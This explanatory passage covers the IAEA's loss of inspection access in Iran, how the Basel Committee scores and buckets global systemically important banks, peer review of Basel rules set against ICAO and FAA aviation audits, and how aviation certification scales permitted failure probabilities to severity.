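Other sources have been a poor substitute for inspections. In early 2026 satellite images showed regular traffic at the entrance to a tunnel complex in Isfahan where Iran had stored enriched uranium, but could not show what the vehicles carried. Iran has also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors have never seen, and the IAEA was "increasingly concerned" about it by November 2026, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

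IAEA staff can still use path analysis to identify Iran's next steps, which would be to enrich the uranium further and turn it into metal. But the time required depends on how much uranium survived and how many centrifuges work, and the IAEA knows neither. Its staff may also be unable to inspect the path they identify as most urgent.

The IAEA can at least refuse to give a false assurance. In November 2026 it reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material. The agency's board had referred Iran to the UN Security Council in September, the first such referral in 20 years (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany jointly pressed Iran to readmit inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*).

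Iran says its enemies have used the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. It also objected when the United States offered a $20 million reward for information about Iran's nuclear work, saying the money could tempt inspectors to spy. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that his staff would try to protect confidential information, and he proposed that inspectors return gradually. Iran ruled out regular monitoring "under the present circumstances".

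## How is a large bank sorted into a capital surcharge bucket?

Every year supervisors score each of the world's largest banks by its share of the group's combined business. A bank with at least 130 points out of 10,000 normally becomes a global systemically important bank (G-SIB) and must hold extra capital. The surcharge starts at 1% of the bank's risk-weighted assets and rises with each further 100 points.

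### What bank capital does

Banks borrow most of the money they lend from depositors and bondholders. The rest, called capital, comes from shareholders, who bought shares and left past profits in the business. Suppose a bank has made $100 of loans with $92 of borrowed money and $8 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay $5, the shareholders bear the loss and depositors lose nothing. If borrowers fail to repay $10, the bank owes $2 more than it owns.

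A higher capital requirement limits how much of its lending a bank can fund with borrowed money. The bank can still lend out the capital itself.

Regulators weight assets by risk before they apply capital requirements. Under the standard weights, $100 of bonds from a very creditworthy government counts as zero and a $100 loan to a company without a credit rating counts in full. International rules require common equity, the safest form of capital, to equal at least 4.5% of these risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5%. The G-SIB surcharge enlarges the buffer. A bank that dips into its buffer does not lose its licence for that alone, but it has to restrict dividends and bonuses.

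### Why the 2008 crisis led to a surcharge

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, lending between banks froze in many countries. Governments then rescued other large banks, including Citigroup and Royal Bank of Scotland, because they feared the consequences of another failure.

Ordinary capital rules protect a bank's own creditors but do not account for the losses its failure would cause elsewhere, and the bank has little reason to consider those losses either. Expected rescues make the problem worse, because lenders who think the government will save a bank charge it less for its risks, and it can profitably take more of them.

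The G20 countries created the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 to coordinate financial regulation. It published its first list of 29 G-SIBs in November 2011 and assigned them to buckets a year later. The surcharges took effect in stages from 2016 to 2019.

### How the score works

The method comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and supervisors agree on international standards. The committee's *Global systemically important banks* explains that the score measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely it is to fail, so a reckless bank and a cautious one with the same business get the same score.

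The Committee collects 13 indicators from a sample that includes the world's 75 largest banks. It divides each bank's figure for an indicator by the sample total and multiplies by 10,000, so a 3% share becomes 300 points. The indicators fall into five categories, each worth a fifth of the total score.

The table scores an imaginary bank:

| Category | Indicators | The bank's shares | Category score | Added to total |
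|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 3% | 300 | 60 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims abroad; liabilities abroad | 4%; 3% | 350 | 70 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets held with other financial firms; liabilities to them; securities issued | 2%; 2.5%; 3% | 250 | 50 |
| Substitutability | Assets held in custody for clients; payments; underwriting; trading volume | 1%; 2%; 2%; 4% | 200 | 40 |
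| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives; hard-to-value assets; securities held for trading or sale | 2%; 1%; 3% | 200 | 40 |
| **Total** | | | | **260** |

Indicators within a category count equally, except in the substitutability category, where underwriting and trading volume each count half as much as custody or payments. Substitutability means how easily other banks could take over a service. A bank with a large share of the world's payments, for example, would be hard to replace.

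With 260 points, this bank belongs in bucket 2. It would have to lose about 31 points to reach bucket 1. It could shed more than half of its total exposures, or give up all the business in the complexity row, which would remove 40 points.

### What each bucket costs

The ranges and surcharges below come from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* page. The last column shows the extra capital for a bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets.

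| Bucket | Score | Surcharge | Extra capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | $10 billion |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | $15 billion |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | $20 billion |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | $25 billion |
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | $35 billion |

If that bank rises from 229 points to 230, it needs $5 billion more capital. The next 99 points cost it nothing.

The bank could raise the $5 billion by selling shares or keeping profits, or it could shrink. Its common equity requirement in bucket 1 is 8% (4.5% plus 2.5% plus 1%), or $80 billion. Bucket 2 requires 8.5%, so $80 billion would support only about $941 billion of risk-weighted assets. A bank that held exactly the minimum and raised no capital would have to cut those assets by about 6%, which is why economists have looked for effects on lending.

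### How the Committee drew the lines

The Committee based the size of the surcharge partly on **expected impact**, which is the probability that a bank fails multiplied by the harm its failure would do. The aim is for a G-SIB to have the same expected impact as a large bank that is not systemically important. If the G-SIB's failure would do four times as much harm, the G-SIB should be a quarter as likely to fail.

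Suppose, for illustration, that each extra percentage point of capital halves a bank's probability of failure. A bank then needs one extra point if its failure would do twice the harm, two if it would do four times the harm, and three if it would do eight times the harm.

Few very large banks have failed, so nobody knows precisely how much an extra percentage point of capital lowers the risk of failure. The calculation also depends on which ordinary bank serves as the comparison. The Committee tried several approaches in 2011 and used judgement to choose the final figures.

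The surcharge rises by half a percentage point from each bucket to the next until the last step, where it rises by a full point. The theory alone would suggest increases that get smaller at each step. If harm is proportional to the score, a rise from 130 to 230 points increases harm by 77%, but a rise from 430 to 530 increases it by only 23%.

Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026) explains that regulators try to keep the top bucket, bucket 5, empty to discourage the largest banks from growing further. If a bank did enter it, the Committee would add a sixth bucket with a surcharge of 4.5%, so that there would always be a bucket with a higher surcharge above the largest bank's.

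To set the cut-off, the Committee ranked banks by score and looked for a natural break between a high-scoring cluster and the rest. On data from the end of 2009, 27 banks fell above the break, and home supervisors added two more. The Committee later set the cut-off at 130 points and made each bucket 100 points wide. It has kept the thresholds fixed since the end of 2012.

### When supervisors can override the score

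Supervisors can move a bank to a different bucket, or assign a bucket to a bank that scores below 130, but the Committee expects such cases to be rare. They must base the decision on the harm the bank's failure would cause and support it with evidence that others can verify. They may not treat a bank more leniently because its country has good laws for winding up failed banks.

A bank's home supervisor needs a stronger case to lower its capital requirement than to raise it, and the reverse is true for other countries' authorities. This guards against governments favouring their own banks or handicapping foreign ones.

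The largest standing adjustment is for euro-area banks, which argued that lending between, say, France and Italy should no longer count as cross-border because the two countries share a bank supervisor and a system for handling bank failures. Since 2022 the Committee has calculated a parallel score for these banks that gives them 66% of the reduction they would get if such business counted as domestic. For example, if counting this business as domestic would cut a bank's score by 30 points, its parallel score is about 20 points lower than its original score. The adjustment can change a bank's bucket but cannot take it off the list.

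### How the method has changed

In 2013 the Committee found that the substitutability category affected some banks more than it had intended. A few banks that specialise in holding securities for clients had such a large share of that business that they received very high scores. The Committee capped the category at 500 points, so it can add no more than 100 points to a bank's total score. It later proposed removing the cap, but kept it in the July 2018 revision.

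That revision added trading volume as an indicator and included banks' insurance subsidiaries in several others. The changes first affected scores based on end-2021 data.

On 16 October, the Basel Committee (2026) opened a consultation on the whole method and finalised measures against banks that shrink temporarily before the year-end count. One possible change is a higher reporting threshold. At present, a bank with more than €200 billion of exposures must publish its indicators even if it is too small for the main sample. Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*, calculates that raising the threshold to €350 billion would cut this additional group by 60%.

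### The score is a share

Because each indicator is a share of a total, a bank's score depends on what other banks do. The total exposures of the banks in the sample rose from €66.3 trillion at the end of 2013 to €112.3 trillion at the end of 2024. If a bank's exposures had stayed at €2 trillion over that period, its size score would have fallen from 302 to 178.

Scores would also stay the same if every bank in the sample halved its business, although the failure of any one of them would probably do less damage. If the sample consisted of 75 identical banks, each would score 133 and become a G-SIB, however small it was. The score therefore shows which banks dominate the system, but not whether the system as a whole has become more dangerous.

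In the Committee's published totals, privately traded derivatives in the sample fell by 21% and hard-to-value assets by 35% between the end of 2013 and the end of 2017. By the end of 2024, these derivatives were 12% above their 2013 level and hard-to-value assets were 27% above theirs. The sample and some definitions changed in the meantime, so these comparisons are approximate.

Exchange rates also affect scores, because the Committee converts banks' figures into euros. When the dollar strengthens, American banks' shares of the total rise even if their business has not changed. If one bank corrects its data, that can also change every other bank's score.

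This makes it harder for a bank to predict its bucket than for a driver to check a lorry's weight, but the bank can check the result afterwards. With each list, the Committee publishes the sample totals, every sampled bank's indicators and the thresholds (for the 2025 assessment, see Basel Committee, 2025). Outsiders can use these to reproduce most of the calculation.

### What else rises with designation

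Designation as a G-SIB brings four other kinds of requirement:

- **Loss-absorbing debt.** A G-SIB must have capital and long-term debt equal to at least 18% of its risk-weighted assets, in addition to its buffers. If the bank fails, authorities can cancel the debt or turn it into shares, so bondholders bear losses that taxpayers might otherwise cover. Chinese G-SIBs have until 2028 to reach the full 18%.
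- **A higher leverage ratio.** This compares capital with total exposures, without weighting them by risk. A G-SIB's requirement rises by half of its surcharge.
- **Resolution planning.** The bank and its regulators plan how authorities could wind it down without a public rescue. Senior regulators from the main countries where it operates review the plan together.
- **Closer supervision.** According to the Financial Stability Board (2025), supervisors expect more of a G-SIB's risk management, internal controls and ability to gather data on its risks from across the group.

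Of these, only the leverage requirement increases from one bucket to the next. The 18% standard is the same for a bank with 135 points as for one with 500. Moving from 129 points to 130 therefore adds much more to a bank's requirements than the 1% surcharge alone, particularly if the bank has issued little suitable debt.

### The 2025 and 2026 lists

The FSB publishes the list each November, using data from the end of the previous year. A higher surcharge takes effect in January, fourteen months after publication and about two years after the date of the data. A lower surcharge applies immediately unless the national authority delays it.

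In 2025 the list contained the same 29 banks as the year before. Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China (ICBC) moved from bucket 2 to bucket 3, and Deutsche Bank dropped from bucket 2 to bucket 1. The Financial Stability Board attributed the moves largely to changes in the complexity of the banks' business.

The 2026 list, published on 25 November, again had 29 banks, and only two changed buckets. BNP Paribas moved up to bucket 3 and the Japanese bank MUFG moved down to bucket 1 (Gandel, 2026, *BNP Paribas moves up global systemic bank list, capital buffer rises*).

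| Bucket | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|
| 5 (3.5%) | None |
| 4 (2.5%) | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 (2.0%) | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, ICBC |
| 2 (1.5%) | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Crédit Agricole, Goldman Sachs, UBS |
| 1 (1.0%) | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, BPCE, Deutsche Bank, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

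These are the international minimums. The Federal Reserve sets surcharges for American banks by its own method, and Walker (2026) reports in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record* that six of them face higher surcharges under that method.

National rules can soften the effect of moving to a higher bucket, as they do for BNP Paribas. The bank's G-SIB surcharge will rise from 1.5% to 2% in January 2028. But France also sets a buffer for banks that matter to the domestic economy, and only the higher of the two counts. Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) puts the domestic buffer at 1.75% in 2027 and 2% in 2028, so the buffer that applies will rise by only a quarter of a percentage point. The bank's leverage requirement would also rise, from 3.85% to 4.10%, if nothing else changes.

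Chinese banks' combined scores have overtaken those of American banks for the first time. Mok (2026), in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores*, links this to American banks' lower scores for size and substitutability.

### Did designated banks shrink or lend less?

When the FSB first assigned buckets in 2012, four banks were in the 2.5% bucket: Citigroup, Deutsche Bank, HSBC and JPMorgan. Only JPMorgan is there now. Deutsche Bank has fallen to bucket 1, the lowest, but it also suffered years of losses and legal penalties and closed much of its trading business, so its decline is weak evidence of the surcharge's effect.

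Economists have tried to isolate the effect of designation by comparing G-SIBs with other large banks before and after 2011. Violon, Durant and Toader studied 97 banks between 2005 and 2016 and found that designated banks slowed the growth of their balance sheets relative to the others and had more capital for each dollar of assets. Shareholders' returns fell, but the researchers found no sign that the banks had cut lending to the wider economy.

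In a 2021 working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, Goel, Lewrick and Mathur found that banks' response to the surcharge depended on their profits. Less profitable G-SIBs reduced their systemic importance compared with similarly unprofitable banks outside the regime. More profitable G-SIBs kept growing in step with their peers, presumably because they could build capital from earnings and had more to lose by shrinking. For these banks, the surcharge added protection against failure but did not discourage growth.

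Studies of individual loans can account for demand better, because they can compare what different banks lend to similar borrowers. Behn and Schramm used data on syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one large borrower. They found no effect on G-SIBs' total lending, but that the banks shifted towards safer borrowers.

Favara, Ivanov and Rezende estimated from confidential Federal Reserve loan data that each extra percentage point of surcharge reduced a G-SIB's lending commitments to an American company by roughly 3% to 4% relative to other banks. The companies generally borrowed elsewhere, so their total borrowing and investment did not fall noticeably. This suggests that the surcharge cost the economy little, but some risk moved to banks with lighter requirements.

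In all these comparisons, some of the measured effect may come from other reforms of the same years, including stress tests and limits on trading. The FSB chose the banks because they were large and complex, and those reforms affected such banks most.

The studies also do not show whether the extra capital prevents failures, and there has been only one major test. Credit Suisse was a G-SIB in bucket 1 and reported common equity of 14.1% of risk-weighted assets at the end of 2022, far above the international minimum. But clients had lost confidence after years of scandals and losses, and withdrew money faster than the bank could replace it. In March 2023 the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS with public support, although authorities had spent years preparing a resolution plan. The merger increased UBS's share of most indicators, and UBS moved up to bucket 2 that November.

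## Who checks that countries apply the same tiers?

Like every other Basel standard, the surcharge buckets can only be applied by banking supervisors once their country has written them into its rules. Since 2012, regulators from other countries have compared each member's rules with the standards, and the Basel Committee has published a grade. Members have closed hundreds of gaps during these reviews, but the EU kept some of its largest ones despite a poor grade in 2014. A bad rating can have more serious consequences in aviation, where the United States can stop a country's airlines from adding flights to the US.

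### Why Basel standards bind no country

No treaty gives the Basel Committee power over governments, and under its charter its decisions have no legal force. Members commit to adopting the standards, but a country's parliament can reject or amend them, and other members cannot take that country to court.

Each country wants foreign banks to be safe, because losses cross borders, as they did in 2008. But a government can help its own banks compete by letting them hold a little less capital than their rivals. The Basel Committee introduced the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) to expose such differences. According to the Committee's *RCAP Jurisdictional assessments*, the programme now covers 28 jurisdictions with 90% of the world's banking assets.

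### How regulators review each other

Under the programme, members report whether they have adopted each standard on time, and the Basel Committee shows their progress on a colour-coded dashboard. Teams of foreign experts then check whether the adopted rules match the standards. The Committee also studies outcomes, because banks under identical rules can still calculate different risk weights. In 2013 it compared banks' own estimates of the risk of their loans and found that differences in method could move a bank's reported capital ratio up to two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark.

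The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Handbook for jurisdictional assessments* (2025) describes the review of a country's rules, which takes about a year. The country first assesses itself. Two experts then examine each area, and the country can comment on their draft and amend its rules before a cut-off date. The full Committee approves the report by consensus, without the assessed country taking part.

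Each part of the rules gets a grade, and so does the whole:

| Grade | Combined effect of the gaps on financial stability or fair competition |
|---|---|
| Compliant | None |
| Largely compliant | Limited |
| Partially non-compliant | Significant |
| Non-compliant | Severe, or the country has not adopted the standard |

Until October 2025 the third grade was called "materially non-compliant". The Basel Committee changed the name "for greater clarity", according to its *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2022), though the new name also sounds milder.

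Assessors judge whether a gap is material by its effect on banks' reported ratios. They recalculate the ratios as if the country had followed the standard, using a sample of banks that normally holds at least 60% of the country's relevant banking assets. Where they cannot calculate an effect, such as that of a missing rule on risk management, they rely on judgement. They also consider whether a gap that is not material now could become so within three years.

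Stricter rules in one area cannot make up for weaker ones in another. The overall grade should normally be no more than one step above the worst grade for any part, so one serious gap can lower the grade of an otherwise compliant set of rules.

### The EU's grade in 2014

The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2014) graded the EU materially non-compliant overall. Of 14 parts of the rules, it graded eight compliant, four largely compliant, one materially non-compliant and one non-compliant. A Canadian regulator led the assessment team, which included experts from Australia, Hong Kong, Japan, Mexico, Switzerland and the United States. The team covered the nine EU countries on the Committee and tested how gaps between the EU's rules and Basel III affected 20 banks.

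The worst gap was in the rules for derivatives, contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. A derivative loses value if the other party looks less likely to pay, even before anyone defaults. Basel III required banks to hold capital against such losses, but the EU exempted contracts with pension funds, many public bodies and most non-financial companies. The exemption had a severe effect on capital ratios at five of the 20 banks.

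The other main gaps were:

| Subject | What EU rules allowed | The EU's defence |
|---|---|---|
| Government debt | Banks that used their own risk models elsewhere could permanently apply the standard weight, often zero, to government debt | Guidelines due by 2018 would limit the practice |
| Small businesses | Banks could multiply the capital requirement by 0.7619 | Local economic conditions justified it, and a review was due by 2017 |
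| Mortgages | Banks could give the safer part of a large loan a low weight | The Basel text did not clearly forbid this |
| Insurance subsidiaries | Supervisors could let a bank avoid deducting its investment from its capital | The stricter condition came from guidance issued after the EU had drafted its law |

The small-business multiplier almost exactly cancels one of the buffers. Total capital, which includes weaker forms than common equity, must equal 8% of risk-weighted assets plus the buffer of 2.5%. A fully weighted loan of €1 million therefore needs €105,000 of capital. The multiplier of 0.7619 reduces that to €80,000, which is the requirement without the buffer.

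Suppose a bank issues a €90,000 mortgage on a home worth €100,000. The EU let the bank weight the first €80,000 at 35% and the remaining €10,000 at 100%, for a total of €38,000 in risk-weighted assets. The assessors argued that the 35% weight was meant for loans with a substantial margin of security, which a loan for 90% of the home's value might not have.

The EU accepted that the derivatives exemption departed from Basel III, but saw little point in changing its law while the Committee was revising the standard. It also stressed that all 20 banks remained well capitalised after correcting for differences in how capital ratios were defined, although the assessors were grading the rules rather than the banks' safety.

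### What changed afterwards

In its final Basel III package of December 2017, the Committee moved towards the EU by letting countries split home loans, although only the part up to 55% of the property's value could receive the lowest weight. It also gave some small-business loans a lower weight, but the discount was smaller than the EU's.

On insurance, the EU had complained that the Basel Committee was marking it down over guidance published as an answer to a frequently asked question. Under the Committee's current handbook, such an answer can clarify a standard but cannot be the sole basis for finding a gap. The EU's objections may not have caused these changes, but a grade can reflect a disputed standard as well as a weak national rule.

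The EU did not close its most serious gap. Lawmakers extended the small-business discount to larger loans in 2019 and kept the derivatives exemptions in their 2024 law on the final Basel III package. *Implementation of Basel standards* (2020), the Basel Committee's report to the G20, shows that the nine countries still had their 2014 grade in November 2020.

### Rules rewritten before the grade

Many other countries changed their rules during their reviews. China's review began in January 2013. In July its regulator issued further notices, based partly on the review, that brought its rules on disclosure and on exposures to clearing houses closer to the standards (beSpacific's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP) Assessment of Basel III regulations* (2013)). The report, published in September, graded China compliant. Hong Kong and Mexico also amended their rules during their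 reviews, which they passed, according to The Philippine Star's *Hong Kong, Mexico pass Basel III review* (2015).

Across all Basel Committee members, assessors found more than 1,200 departures from the capital standards, and countries corrected most of them during the reviews. They also corrected the vast majority of more than 200 departures from a standard on holding cash and easily sold assets. By the end of the first round of capital reviews, 15 jurisdictions were compliant and three were largely compliant. The other nine were the EU countries, which the Committee had assessed together.

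These counts are good evidence that the reviews changed rules, because the corrections had to be made before a known date and responded to specific findings. They are weaker evidence about safety. A missing phrase and an exemption that inflates the ratios of five large banks each count as one departure, and assessors don't check whether banks follow the amended rules.

### Does publicity or market pressure work?

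Publicity annoyed the EU. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* reported that a preliminary finding "touched a raw nerve". But the main gaps remained after that finding, and after the final grade two years later.

Whether a rule gets corrected probably depends more on who controls it than on embarrassment. A bank regulator can often correct a technical rule itself, whereas the EU's exemptions were in legislation. Its parliament had wanted to spare companies and pension funds extra costs and avoid disrupting the market for government debt. The credit rating agency Fitch warned that full compliance would require changing that legislation (The Global Treasurer, *EU Could Struggle with Full Basel Compliance, says Fitch*, 2014).

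Fitch also thought compliance would help restore investors' confidence in banks' risk weights. If investors distrust a country's rules, they could charge its banks more for funding, which would give the government a reason to change the rules. But the 2014 report did not name the five banks with the most severe gaps, so investors could not use it to single them out. Investors also learn little from a country-wide grade about a bank that holds far more capital than the minimum.

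National supervisors could respond more quickly by requiring extra capital from individual banks. The Basel Committee noted that some EU countries did this to offset the derivatives exemption, while others believed that the law prevented them. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* argued that the European Central Bank could improve compliance before any change in the law.

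### Late and uneven adoption of the final package

The final Basel III package was due to take effect in January 2022, but the Committee postponed it to 2023 because of the pandemic. Its most contested part is a floor that limits how far a bank can reduce its risk-weighted assets by using its own models. Once the floor is fully phased in, the total cannot fall below 72.5% of what the standard weights would give.

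All three of the largest Western banking jurisdictions missed the 2023 date:

| Jurisdiction | Timing | Main departure or dispute |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Regulators proposed rules in July 2023 but had not finalised any by the end of 2025 | Large banks objected to an estimated 16% rise in capital requirements |
| EU | Most rules applied from January 2025; it delayed those on trading risk to January 2027 | Temporary relief from the floor for some company loans and mortgages |
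| United Kingdom | Regulators moved the main start date to January 2027, with some rules on trading models a year later | Adjustments to limit the effect on small-business and infrastructure lending |

Delay in the United States gave other regulators a reason to wait. British regulators said in January 2025 that they were waiting for clarity about American plans, and the EU cited fair competition when it delayed its trading rules.

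Assessors will grade how faithfully members have adopted the package. The first reports were due in the last quarter of 2026, including one on British leverage rules, according to the Basel Committee's *RCAP assessment schedule for member jurisdictions*. The equivalent reports on the EU and the United States are due in the second quarter of 2027. A member that has not published all its final rules on risk-weighted assets by 1 January 2028, five years after the package was supposed to take effect, will automatically get the lowest grade until it publishes them.

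### Audits and border restrictions in aviation

Since 1999, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, has audited how countries oversee aviation safety. Its auditors examine each country's laws and check whether the national authority has enough qualified inspectors and corrects the problems those inspectors find. ICAO cannot ground an airline, but it publishes a percentage score for each country and a warning about any serious safety concern that the country fails to resolve promptly.

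The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs a separate programme that puts a country in Category 1 if its aviation authority meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it does not. Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones, and American airlines cannot sell seats on those flights under their own flight numbers. The rating applies to every airline the authority oversees, including well-run ones.

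| | Basel review | ICAO audit | FAA rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judges | Regulators from other member countries | ICAO's auditors | The regulator of one destination country |
| What they examine | The text of the rules and its effect on sample banks | Laws, staff and actual oversight | Whether the aviation authority meets ICAO standards |
| Direct result of a bad finding | A published grade | A low score or published warning | Limits on flights and ticket sales |

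The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not open new routes to the United States, their largest foreign market, while their American competitors could. Mexico changed its aviation law, strengthened its aviation regulator with American help and regained Category 1 in September 2023. The restriction immediately hurt companies that could lobby for change, though the case does not show that it alone caused the reforms.

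A published warning can also lead other countries to impose restrictions. After ICAO found serious problems with how Thailand certified its airlines in 2015, Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai carriers. Thailand created a new aviation authority and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the warning in 2017. The FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2 in December 2015 and did not restore Category 1 until 2025. By then few Thai companies had much to lose from the rating, because Thai Airways had stopped flying to the United States before the downgrade.

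### When a grade is enough

Banking and aviation show that countries will accept review when they share an interest in each other's safety. That interest is weaker when a lighter rule helps local companies compete, so a reviewer's grade alone is least likely to persuade a country to drop the exemptions that help its companies most.

Reviewers also need a clear standard to compare rules with. In 2014 the Basel Committee's assessors doubted whether some shares issued by cooperative banks were safe enough to count as common equity. The amounts were large, but the assessors left the issue out of the grade because the Basel text did not specify how much flexibility such banks should have.

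Reviewers' access to evidence matters for a similar reason. The team received only combined figures for the 20 banks, so it mostly could not tell how the effects differed between countries. By contrast, ICAO's auditors can question inspectors and look at their records, and IAEA inspectors can measure the nuclear material itself.

Finally, a bad grade has to have consequences for the people who can change the rules. A restriction at the border can create them, but only if the country imposing it has a market that others need. The restriction also hurts that country's own travellers and companies, as when Delta had to stop selling seats on Aeromexico's flights under the Delta code. Restricting European banks in the same way would be riskier for the United States, because the EU could retaliate against American banks.

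## How does aviation scale the proof it demands to the harm a failure could cause?

The more harm a failure could cause, the rarer an aircraft manufacturer must show it to be. The limit for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is about one in a billion per flight hour for an airliner and about one in a million for a small single-engine aeroplane. Software whose errors could cause the worst failures must also go through the strictest development process. This system works only if engineers first judge the harm correctly, which they failed to do for the Boeing 737 MAX.

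### Type certification

A type certificate is an aviation authority's approval of an aircraft design. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which rules apply and how the manufacturer will show that the design meets them. The manufacturer then submits analyses and test results, and FAA pilots fly the aircraft. Each aircraft built to the certified design also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

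A manufacturer can also apply to amend an existing certificate. The changed parts, and any parts they affect, must normally meet the latest rules, but the rest need only meet the older ones. The 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in 2017, still relied partly on rules from 1967, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

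US rules sort whole aircraft into tiers by size. Part 23 of the regulations covers aeroplanes that carry up to 19 passengers and weigh up to 19,000 pounds (8,618 kg), and Part 25 covers larger "transport" aeroplanes. The rules also grade each function on board by the worst effect its failure could have.

### Failure classes and their limits

The limits for transport aeroplanes appear in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024):

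| Failure class | Worst effect | Permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress, perhaps injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew can no longer be relied on to do their tasks; a few people seriously hurt or killed | About 1 in 10 million |
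| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in 1 billion |

Manufacturers do not have to calculate the probability of minor failures, because normal industry practice is good enough. Catastrophic failures must have a low probability, and no single failure can be allowed to cause one, however reliable the part. An engineer who finds a part whose failure alone could be catastrophic usually has to add a backup or change the design.

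### Where one in a billion comes from

British officials worked out the figure in the 1960s and 1970s, starting with their certification of Concorde:

1. Severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours.
2. Roughly 10% of them resulted from faults in the aircraft's systems, so the limit for all such faults together should be one accident per 10 million hours.
3. An aircraft has no more than about 100 possible catastrophic system failures, so each can have a hundredth of that total, or one per billion hours.

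In figures, that is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹.

Of the three inputs, only the accident rate came from historical records. The 10% was a rough estimate, and the officials assumed 100 failures because adding up the probability of every hazard on every design was impractical. If an aircraft had 500 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, they would together cause one accident per 2 million hours, five times the intended rate.

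A fleet of 1,000 airliners that each fly 3,000 hours a year accumulates 3 million hours annually. If each of the 100 catastrophic failures occurred at the maximum allowed rate, any particular one would happen about once in 333 years, but one of the 100 would happen about every three years.

The FAA adopted the British figures in 1982 and has not changed them, although flying has become much safer. It argues that the results in service are still acceptable. It treats the figures as guidelines and may accept a result up to three times the limit for a catastrophic failure. But a calculation that meets the limit is not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

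### A looser limit for small aeroplanes

The FAA's *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011) repeats the British calculation with different inputs. Single-engine aeroplanes under 6,000 pounds had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours of flying in poor visibility. Systems caused about 10% of those accidents, and the FAA assumed ten possible catastrophic failures instead of 100. The limit for each failure is therefore 10⁻⁴ × 0.1 ÷ 10 = 10⁻⁶ per flight hour.

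The FAA set limits for four classes of small aeroplane:

| Class | Typical aeroplane | Major | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One piston engine, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ |
| II | Several engines or a turbine, up to 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁷ |
| III | Over 6,000 lb | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁸ |
| IV | Commuter aeroplanes | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁹ |

The method starts from each group's past accidents, so the aeroplanes with the worst record get the loosest limit. The FAA defends this on grounds of cost. Pilots' decisions cause most accidents in small aeroplanes, often because the pilot has lost track of terrain or weather. Electronic maps and terrain warnings help, but owners will not install them if certification makes them too expensive, so an imperfect warning system may save more lives than a nearly perfect one that few people can afford.

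As evidence, the FAA cites a study of its Capstone programme, which put new cockpit equipment into aircraft in Alaska and reduced accident rates. The FAA says such equipment would have been too costly for the two lightest classes under a single strict standard. The accident data support the benefit of the equipment, but the FAA relies on its own judgement about how many owners would have gone without it at a higher price.

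### The 2017 rewrite of Part 23

Congress told the FAA in 2013 to simplify the rules for small aeroplanes and gave it until December 2015. The new Part 23 took effect in August 2017. It replaced the old divisions, which depended largely on weight and type of engine, with four certification levels:

| Level | Passengers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 |
| 2 | 2 to 6 |
| 3 | 7 to 9 |
| 4 | 10 to 19 |

Each level is also divided at 250 knots into a low-speed and a high-speed group. An aeroplane's level and speed affect, for instance, how well it must climb after an engine fails.

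Weight and engine type had been stand-ins for complexity and performance, but they became less reliable as designs changed. A light aeroplane could now have the speed and electronics of a much larger one. The number of passengers measures more directly how many people a crash could kill, though it does not measure how complex the aircraft is.

The rewrite also replaced many requirements for specific design features with rules that state the result a designer must achieve and leave the method to standards the FAA accepts. According to Lectromec, an aircraft wiring company, one of these standards, ASTM F3309, offers a simplified way to assess the safety of Level 1 and Level 2 aeroplanes without detailed calculations. The 2011 guidance with the four weight-based classes remains active, so designers may encounter both schemes.

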